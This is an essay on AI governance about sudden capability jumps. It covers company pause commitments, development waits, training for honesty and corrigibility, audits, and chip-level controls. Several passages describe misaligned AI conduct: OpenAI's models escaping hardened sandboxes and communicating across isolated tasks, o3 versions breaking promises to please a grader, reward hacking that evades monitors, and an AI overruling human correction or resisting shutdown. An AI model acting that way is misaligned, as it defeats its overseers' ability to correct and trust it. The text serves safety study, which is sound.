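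The promise also had an exception. GovAI points out that the 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Many readers still thought the promise was binding, and GovAI says Anthropic failed to correct them.

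On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped this commitment. The company argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It also said that it was hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, and cited a political climate hostile to regulation and future requirements that no company could meet alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

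Anthropic withdrew the promise before anything had triggered it. This fits the payoff example, because a company that sees a rival catching up has reason to drop a burdensome promise early, while it can still present the change as an honest revision. Doing so is easy when the company set the rule itself. Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy by 26 May.

GovAI's reviewers at first disliked the change but came to think that admitting the constraint was better than leaving in place a promise the company would probably have broken. They add that the old rule discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to pause. Any promise to continue unless danger is shown has this serious flaw, since it gives the people doing the measuring a reason not to find danger. A default stop tempts them instead to accept weak evidence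 of safety.

The change reduced trust in Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. This loss of trust also weakens reciprocal promises, since a company will pause only if it believes its rival will too.

### OpenAI's two pauses

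OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. The August pause partly followed a rule set in advance. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in its model Astra, as it explained the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with the model wherever that work didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

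OpenAI decided much of its two-week training pause at the time, although its April 2025 framework had called for a halt to further development at "Critical" and *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the pause as a commitment under that framework. OpenAI gave two reasons for pausing, the July break-in at Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra, and only the second related to the threshold. If the two weeks were over when OpenAI announced them, the pause had begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The pause was also narrower than the halt in the framework, since smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued. OpenAI chose the length itself because the framework set no minimum.

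From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models in response to the model that had reached the outside chatbot. The August rule on alerts covered only the activity that had raised the alarm, so OpenAI improvised the company-wide pause. The terms for resuming were closer to a default stop, because work could restart only after OpenAI had confirmed that its fixes worked and had attacked them in further tests. The model involved would never resume training. The company then moved frontier training into environments with no live internet access. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company's own models, acting as attackers, found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

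These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop valuable work at short notice, and they show that it may do so alone, at least briefly. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not follow in August and said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. But both pauses began only after somebody noticed a test result or an incident, so neither would have started on day 30 of the 60-day case, when nobody had seen anything wrong.

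### Limiting the size of the jump

Some commitments aim to make a jump smaller instead of governing what happens after one. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of later models. He proposed that US law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) calls the gap between the two figures a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

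The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement. If a new model could start work on its successor immediately, a company might build several generations between two checks. With a 14-day wait, at most four new models in a row could start contributing to research within 60 days, even if building each one took no time. With a 60-day wait, only one could, so a company that checks its models every 60 days would have begun a check on each model before letting it help build another.

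The wait starts automatically if it applies to every new model. The wait Amodei proposes for law covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone would have to measure a model's capabilities before the wait could start. In the 60-day case, staff thought the day-30 model was merely a better programmer. If the company still applied the 14-day wait, the model would stay out of capability research until day 44, and a week of testing begun on day 30 would reveal the danger in time. But Anthropic's promise doesn't require that testing, and it wouldn't stop staff from using the model for other work on the company's code and computing clusters.

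Critics have mostly asked how much time the wait would add. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposed that six more generations of models would take Anthropic past the point where it could still stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, which he called a generous estimate because it assumes no progress during the waits.

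Progress would continue during the wait, since researchers could keep using the previous model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) account for this using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, and estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, gives estimates for two earlier milestones in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

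| Length of wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The first two columns of estimates are Lifland's, and the last is from Gould and Bostock. The agreement between the two sets is weaker evidence than it looks, because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland stresses that his figures are the middle of wide ranges, and that he generously assumed the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Even so, the results fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk. They don't measure the other benefit, which is that there would be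 fewer unchecked generations between checks.

Anthropic also put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't satisfactory by then. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Lifland's modelling suggests that, because other research continues in the meantime, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but this doesn't restrict internal use.

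### Agreed limits on capability

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. The plan would apply a "stop unless safety is shown" rule to the whole industry, and it would depend on a measure of capability that everyone accepts.

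OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower figure means better prediction. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He gave Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

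Kaplan's objection matters a great deal for jumps. In the 60-day case, the dangerous ability came from post-training, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The model's perplexity might hardly have changed on day 30, in which case the company would have stayed within the agreed limit. A perplexity limit would work better against a jump from a much larger pre-training run.

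Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a cap doesn't require anyone to judge how capable a model is or whether a safety argument is sound, and he expects people to keep disputing those judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. The cap would slow jumps that come from a surge in research effort, but a single new idea that needed little computing power could still cause one.

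### Pacing or stopping

All these proposals let development continue. Amodei argues that extra time is worth having only if researchers can use it. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. They can learn more from today's models, so he wants progress slow enough for safety work to keep up. He rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

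Amodei also hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices attract staff and customers, so rivals copy them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, which is some evidence for this. But Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this tradeoff is not worthwhile because he thinks even the best current practices are badly inadequate.

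Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

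Häggström goes further, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its rivals do. He objects to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait alone. In the payoff example, whether a company should pause alone depends on how much a disaster would cost it. Continuing gains it $30 billion of the market and adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. That is worthwhile if the disaster would cost it $100 billion, but above $300 billion the company does better to pause even when its rival won't, and human extinction would be far worse than a loss of that size. Anthropic replies that pausing might not lower the chance of disaster at all if it hands the lead to someone less careful.

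## Building safe behaviour in during training

Each company that continues does so because it believes its own AI will be safe, and that depends largely on the model's own dispositions. If training makes a model honest and willing to accept correction, that safeguard is present wherever the model runs, including in an unscheduled new version on day 30. Nobody has to notice the jump, keep a promise or switch anything on. Built-in behaviour is therefore the most attractive of the measures that might survive a jump, but it is also the least certain, because nobody knows whether the disposition will last as the model's abilities grow.

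In the 60-day case, a disposition to behave safely that lasted through the jump would make the 37 days of internal use far less dangerous. The new version would report the unknown security holes it found while working on the company's code, and it would leave other networks alone. It would also refuse to help a dishonest employee attack another company, unless the employee deceived it about the purpose. The disposition would not protect against a thief who had a copy of the weights.

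### Before the ability appears, or after a test finds a fault

A developer can shape a model's behaviour before the model has a dangerous ability, or correct the behaviour after a test finds a fault. Only behaviour shaped beforehand can survive a jump in capability, because a correction on day 67 comes after the model has already been used internally for 37 days.

Trying to correct a fault can also make it harder to find. In reinforcement learning, models sometimes learn to cheat at a task, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer can add an automated monitor that penalises any cheating it detects. But the penalty can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, since those still earn the full reward (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*).

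When a monitor detects cheating, their alternative, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from it to a designated set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. In their experiments, removing these parameters could also prevent cheating that the monitor had never caught. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors, and the method needs a monitor that catches some of the cheating.

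One reason to start early is that reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour the model already produces at least occasionally, so behaviour that is common at the start has an advantage. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates this "rich-get-richer" effect with a simple mathematical model. Geodesic focuses on the properties a model has just before heavy reinforcement learning begins. An early advantage for honesty is valuable, but it can disappear if later training rewards dishonesty more than honesty.

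### Soares's sharp left turn

The best-known argument that built-in behaviour will fail comes from Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, an essay of 2022. He predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities start to work well far outside the situations it trained in while its alignment does not. His reasoning has three premises:

1. Capabilities generalise broadly. Very different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, much as counting apples and counting coins teach the same arithmetic. Once an AI has learned these lessons well enough, it can master fields such as bioengineering without specific training for its most impressive feats.
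2. Nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards what people want. Clear thinking is useful for almost any goal, so an AI can get better at it whatever its goal happens to be.
3. Growing ability works against earlier restraints. An AI that plans well can work out that being shut down would prevent it from achieving almost anything, which gives it a reason to override a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

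If all three are true, a leap in capability makes an AI more capable without preserving what its developers trained it to want. Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, that trains its AI systems in games and simulations. They learn to let certain characters remove them from a game, and they answer moral questions correctly, so the company decides that alignment was easy. Then its AI makes the leap. The training that made its beliefs more accurate still works, but the training that made it accept shutdown no longer does.

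Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes, but it did so by giving them a taste for food and sex. When people became clever enough to reason about reproduction, they invented contraception rather than pursuing reproduction for its own sake.

He admits that his theory predicts AI systems will do better and better on alignment tests until the leap, so good results don't count against it. That makes the theory hard to refute before the leap, though he says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. A developer worried about jumps also can't treat good results on a weaker model as a refutation, because the dispute is over whether those results carry over to a much stronger one.

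### Replies to the three premises

The first premise relies on the human example, which Pope (2023) explains differently in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which evolution makes one. Other animals lose almost everything they have learned when they die, but human culture preserved some of what people learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, Pope calculates, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

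On this account, people leapt ahead because they recovered an enormous amount of wasted learning. AI developers have no comparable waste to recover, because they put their computing power into training one large model instead of running billions of steps of learning and throwing away the results. Pope concludes that we can learn nothing from evolution about how abruptly AI will improve.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard is too strict. Few historical comparisons would be left if people had to discard every one whose mechanism they understood and couldn't find in AI. A reader of Pope's essay added that humanity made a second leap after taking up farming, which his explanation doesn't obviously cover. Pope's argument weakens the analogy, but it isn't evidence that jumps won't happen. He himself thinks that AI could speed up sharply by doing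 AI research or gathering its own training data.

Pope also disputes the second premise. He compares eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in capability and expects none of the techniques to clash catastrophically with any of the advances. If a new type of network disrupted an alignment technique, he thinks ordinary engineering could repair it. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, and he wants researchers to measure how much the advances interfere with the techniques.

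This is a good reason to expect that developers can align the next model with familiar methods. It is less helpful in the 60-day case. A technique can transfer to a new model because people adjust it and apply it again, but in this case nobody knows that such work is needed, so the behaviour has to last without it. Pope's more relevant argument is that training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. The protection this gives after a jump depends on how unfamiliar the new situations are. A model that has learned not to read colleagues' private files will probably apply the lesson to a new computer system, but it might not apply it to a kind of access that no one had thought of.

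Some go further and argue that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* presents this case alongside Soares's and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy the AI has and how closely people supervise it. Its author ends up mostly pessimistic. In the 60-day case, people do supervise the new version, but they think it is only a better programmer and don't know what to look for.

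One reply to the third premise is that a leap may come, but the model itself could preserve its good goals through it. An AI that already has good goals has a reason to protect them, because a future version with different goals would serve the present ones badly. It might avoid new ways of thinking that could change its goals, or ask people how to apply them in unfamiliar cases. For this to work, the AI must acquire good goals before it understands that it is being trained, because an AI that acquired bad goals first could pretend to have good ones. The AI must also be able to reflect on its goals before the leap.

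However, a model that keeps the same goals after a jump in capability may still become unsafe. For example, training might give a customer-service model the goal of high satisfaction scores. While the model is weak, it can raise the scores only by helping customers. After the jump, it can also break into the database and change the scores. Its goal is the same, but changing the scores is now an easier way to reach it than providing good service.

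### Honesty

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent test of whether a disposition lasts. It covers four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that was meant to increase capability and included no safety training.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to know whose preferences the model follows. During reinforcement learning an automated grader scores its answers. Usually the grader rewards what the developer wants, so a model that tries to please the grader looks the same as one that does what the developer intends. To separate the two, the researchers created a conflict:

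1. They had an AI write thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another on documents that reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

In the main honesty task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool. It can then complete its coding assignment only by breaking the promise.

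| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. A developer that tested only the right-hand condition would have seen promise-breaking fall from 24% to 9% and concluded that training had made the model more honest.

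A second task, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern, as did 14 coding tests on matters of style where neither choice is better, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between any two of users, leadership and the law.

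The versions tested had no safety training, so these results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations for the change, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found none that accounted for it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a smaller replication, ran a similar test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always have this effect, and nobody has established which models or training methods are at risk.

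The experiment resembles the 60-day case in one important way, since the dangerous ability there also comes from post-training. But the o3 versions come from successive stages of a run, and the study doesn't test a sudden leap between them. It also suggests a simpler danger than the one Soares describes. A model doesn't have to reason its way out of its training if the training that makes it more capable also teaches it to follow the grader.

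### Why some traits spread during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to test explanations they have mostly argued about in words. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

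A rough calculation shows how training in varied environments can favour general strategies. Suppose each round of training makes any strategy that worked in that round 10% more common. One strategy is a trick that works in a single environment, and another is to work out what the grader wants, which works everywhere. At the start, the trick is 100 times as common as the general strategy. After 100 rounds in the trick's environment, both have grown equally, so the trick is still 100 times as common. If the 100 rounds are instead split evenly over 20 environments, each with its own equally common trick, each trick grows for only five rounds while the general strategy grows for all 100. The general strategy ends up more than 80 times as common as any one trick.

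This is awkward for developers because varied training is also a natural way to make a model more capable. But honesty also earns reward throughout varied training, provided that every grader can recognise it and rewards it. A model that merely seeks reward will then behave honestly too, so training on those rewards won't favour an honest model over a reward-seeking one.

### Good character

Some developers try to give a model a broad character instead of separate rules for every situation. They hope that a model with good general traits will behave well in situations nobody anticipated, which a jump in capability is likely to produce. According to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic first added "character training" with Claude 3, and relied on researchers to check closely how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

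Earlier experiments found that models that learned one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, began to behave badly in unrelated areas as well. This gave some grounds for hoping that good behaviour might spread in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI study. They defined 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated realistic conversations in 12 subject areas that challenged these traits. They then trained two models with the same amount of computing power, one on ordinary reinforcement learning data alone and the other with 5% of that data replaced by the new conversations.

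The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment, safety and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model was significantly worse on 3. In a further experiment, the researchers used only conversations about health as replacements. The resulting model also improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating in code.

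The researchers also used hostile prompts to try to make the models misbehave, and separately trained them to give unsafe medical answers. The model trained with the new conversations resisted the prompts better and kept more of its good behaviour after the harmful training.

In *Beneficial Trait RL*, outside researchers Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main findings on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training conversations weren't good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve. If they're right about the conversations, character training may need better material as models become more capable, and that material would have to be ready before a jump.

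The OpenAI experiment varied the subject and the pressure on the model, but the two models it compared had the same starting point and the same amount of training. In a looser comparison across released models, average scores for the traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking, so the traits have not so far weakened as ability increased. But developers had time to adjust their methods between those releases, which they wouldn't have on day 30. A model that had learned only what graders like could also score well on many of these evaluations. Applying the method of Højmark and colleagues to a model with this kind of character training would help show whether it had learned the traits or only what graders like.

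### Accepting correction and shutdown

A corrigible model lets people correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Corrigibility is especially valuable after a jump because it lets people repair other faults later. If the day-30 version turns out to be dishonest but still accepts correction, the company can fix the model once the dishonesty is discovered. If the model resists correction, the company may be unable to fix it even after discovering the problem on day 67.

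One drawback of corrigibility is that the model will accept correction from whoever controls it, including someone who has stolen its weights. A model with broadly good character might resist a thief, but it might also resist its developer whenever it judged the developer to be wrong. A company that chooses corrigibility therefore depends more on keeping its model's weights secure.

Soares thinks corrigibility is one of the traits most likely to break, because staying in operation helps with nearly every goal. He illustrates the difficulty with a problem from Yudkowsky, in which an AI has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cells, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes great ability, which the AI must then leave unused even though it could do more to make sure the job had succeeded.

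Jagadeesh and colleagues included corrigibility among their 15 traits, and their training improved it and the other six traits they tested on new conversations. But they found it was still a relative weakness of recent models. Their test measures how a model responds in conversation when people redirect it. The models they tested had little power to resist their developers, so they lost nothing by agreeing to a change. A much more capable model might be the first with a real option to resist, and the old scores would then describe behaviour under easier conditions.

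### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, such as papers on how to make a virus more infectious. The model then lacks the means to cause that kind of harm, whatever its motives, unless the missing knowledge comes from another source. If the developer instead adds refusals later, the model still has the knowledge, and an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

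This protection, leaving knowledge out of training, is in place before a jump, and nobody has to notice anything for it to work. It also holds up better than good character if someone steals the weights, because the thief would have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which is harder than removing a habit of refusing.

Whether the protection is strong enough depends on the first premise of Soares's argument. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to master bioengineering without special training. Such an AI could work out much of what the developer had deleted. Pope expects AI systems to struggle to extend their skills to a new field without gathering new data from it. If he is right, filtering should remain effective for subjects that depend on laboratory results, because reasoning alone can't replace an experiment. But a model with internet access could look up the missing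 papers, and a more capable model would make better use of them.

Filtering is much less useful in the 60-day case, where the dangerous ability is finding security holes. That skill overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which the company wants its model to be good at. Removing articles about hacking would not remove the understanding of software that makes hacking possible. Filtering also only covers dangers that someone thought of before training began.

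### Anthropic's bumpers

A different approach is to assume that training will sometimes go wrong and try to catch the mistakes. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) compares this to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. The developer audits the model at several points in training, using many methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training and tries again. Once the model passes, the developer deploys it and continues to monitor it.

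Anthropic proposed this for early systems with roughly the ability of human experts. It argued that researchers probably wouldn't understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given attempt would succeed. Anthropic accepted that the proposal "largely gives up on the ability to make highly-confident, principled arguments for safety".

It also warns that a developer that keeps retraining until a model passes the audits may end up selecting one that evades them. The risk depends on how often training produces a misaligned model and how reliably the audits catch it. The table shows the chance that the passing model is misaligned in a simple case where the attempts are independent and the audits never reject a well-aligned model.

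| Training attempts that produce a misaligned model | Audits catch 90% of misaligned models | Audits catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 33% |
| 95% | 66% | 90% |

After a sudden jump in capability, familiar training methods may fail more often, and the model may be better at getting through the audits. Anthropic expects both problems once systems are substantially superhuman at reasoning. It hopes that AI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then, and that ordinary capability tests and red-teaming will help show when systems have reached that point. Bumpers therefore depend on gradual progress, since someone has to recognise that the audits are no longer good enough.

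The proposal also now looks too optimistic about detection. In 2025 it said that thorough testing before release might have caught essentially all the naturally occurring misalignment seen up to then. Anthropic's own audits have since missed severe misalignment in Claude Mythos 5, although better audits might have caught it.

Audits that look for hidden faults in AI models are improving. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate models in which they had planted such faults. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. But in early attempts, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings because these earned a higher reward. Rosu and Wang also note that current auditing systems largely fail against models deliberately trained to resist them. A misaligned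 model that became much more capable between audits might be at least as hard to expose.

### Guarantees that would hold at any capability

The alternative to testing is an argument that doesn't depend on how capable the model is, as Yudkowsky's omnipotence test demands. One such argument supports corrigibility. Jagadeesh and colleagues credit Hadfield-Menell and others, in work from 2016 and 2017, with the idea that an AI should stay responsive to people when it is uncertain about what they want. In a simple version, an AI is considering an action whose value to people is U, which may be positive or negative. If it acts without asking, it expects to achieve the average value of U, and if it does nothing, it achieves zero. If it lets people decide, and they know the true value, they will allow the action only when U is positive. Therefore

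E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over everything the AI considers possible. The left side is the value of letting people decide, and the right side is the better of acting and doing nothing. The inequality holds however intelligent the AI is, so an AI that wanted only what was best for people would never expect to do better by preventing them from switching it off.

The argument makes two large assumptions: that the AI already wants what people want, which is most of the alignment problem, and that people judge correctly. Suppose the action would bring people either a gain of 10 or a loss of 10, and they judge it wrongly 5% of the time.

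| How sure the AI is that the action would help | Expected value if it acts without asking | Expected value if people decide |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

When the AI is only 60% sure, it does much better by letting people decide. After a jump in capability it may be 99% sure, and then it expects better results from overruling them. Its goals haven't changed, but it now trusts its own judgement more than theirs. People lose little in this example if that confidence is justified, but if the AI has misunderstood what they want, they lose the chance to stop it from acting on that mistake.

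A more ambitious approach would be to prove formally that an AI will never cause a disaster. Researchers would need a precise definition of disaster, a mathematical description of the world accurate enough to predict the effects of the AI's actions, and a way to check every action against both. The proof could hold for any level of intelligence, but only for events that the description covered, and a far more capable model is the most likely to find a method that the description left out. Soares calls the pursuit of provable guarantees "silly". He would be content to call an AI safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

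*Giving AIs safe motivations* proposes a more modest approach that would give evidence instead of proof. The developer first makes sure that an AI follows instructions in situations where a mistake would do no serious harm, and prevents it from faking good behaviour there. The developer then has to show that the behaviour will carry over to situations where a mistake could be disastrous and which can't be safely tested. Better tools for seeing inside models would help with this step, as would building AI from more transparent parts or replacing today's opaque neural networks with a different kind of system. A jump in capability means the behaviour has to carry over much further, because a situation that was harmless with the day-0 version can be dangerous with its replacement.

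## Controls built into AI chips and data centres

AI models can't run without chips. A hardware-level control is a limit on computing that chips or data-centre equipment enforce, whatever AI software they are running. Such a limit doesn't depend on the model's character or goals, and some designs would work even if nobody knew what the model could do. But the designs that do best in the 60-day case have not been built, and most of the controls that companies already have take effect only when someone gives an order.

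### Proving what a chip is running

Attestation is a procedure by which a chip proves its identity and reports which software it has loaded. It relies on digital signatures, which need two matching keys. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own private key and records the matching public key.
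2. A checking computer sends the chip a random number, so that the chip's owner can't replay an old answer.
3. The chip computes a fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes, and signs it together with the random number.
4. The checking computer verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes mature versions of this technology for Intel, AMD and ARM processors, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has the required protected hardware. The H100 also has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and power. A regulator could adapt these counters to limit how much computing a chip does, but that would take extra circuitry, and nobody had a working prototype.

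In the 60-day case, attestation could reveal on day 30 that the weights had changed, because their fingerprint would be different, but not that the new version can break into networks. *Resourced Authority* (2026) explains that a chip can report only what it can count, such as operations or running time, so people have to judge outside the chip whether a model has done harm. Attestation also stops nothing unless someone makes a permission depend on it. For example, the standard that ties weights to approved hardware makes access to the decryption key depend on attestation.

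### Reporting where a chip is

A location check adds a stopwatch to attestation. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip between a landmark server and the chip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

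*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away, because the operator can add a delay. A government therefore needs landmarks close to the places where it has allowed the chips to be. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe other ways to cheat. If the server assumes ordinary internet delays, a fast private line can make a chip seem closer than it is, and someone who controls a landmark can falsify the timing. The check also can't find a chip that is still in its shipping crate.

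Even so, they rate the method as highly effective and cheap, estimating that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. A rudimentary version has worked on H100 chips, and NVIDIA is developing its own version. In-person inspections also have weaknesses. In a 2026 US case, prosecutors allege that smugglers sent servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers.

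A location check would not help with the new version on day 30, because the chips stay in the same place when capability jumps. It is more useful against thieves, who need chips to run a stolen model, and it helps authorities find machines they may later want to shut down.

### Licences that run out

Offline licensing goes further, because a chip stops working unless it receives regular permission. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version in which the licence is a small file, signed with a regulator's private key, that names one chip and the number of clock cycles it may run. The paper's example licence, for 10¹⁵ cycles, would last about six days on a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second.

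1. When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence it hasn't used.
2. It checks the regulator's signature and confirms that the licence names this chip.
3. It records the licence as used and adds the permitted cycles to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip works.
5. At zero, the chip halts until it has another valid licence.

In this version, firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, does the checking. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the checks into the circuits instead. Each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", each controlling an essential operation such as addition or routing data. A block produces a random number, and the regulator signs a licence valid only for that number. Without a recent licence, the block stops its part of the chip. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so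 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100.

Petrie prefers a chip that stops unless it receives a licence, because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline or in an unknown place. A licence can reach even an isolated data centre on a disk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this kind of licensing a pause button that governments could use after the chips have left the factory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip without a licence could instead continue at reduced capacity.

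### A 30-day licence in the 60-day case

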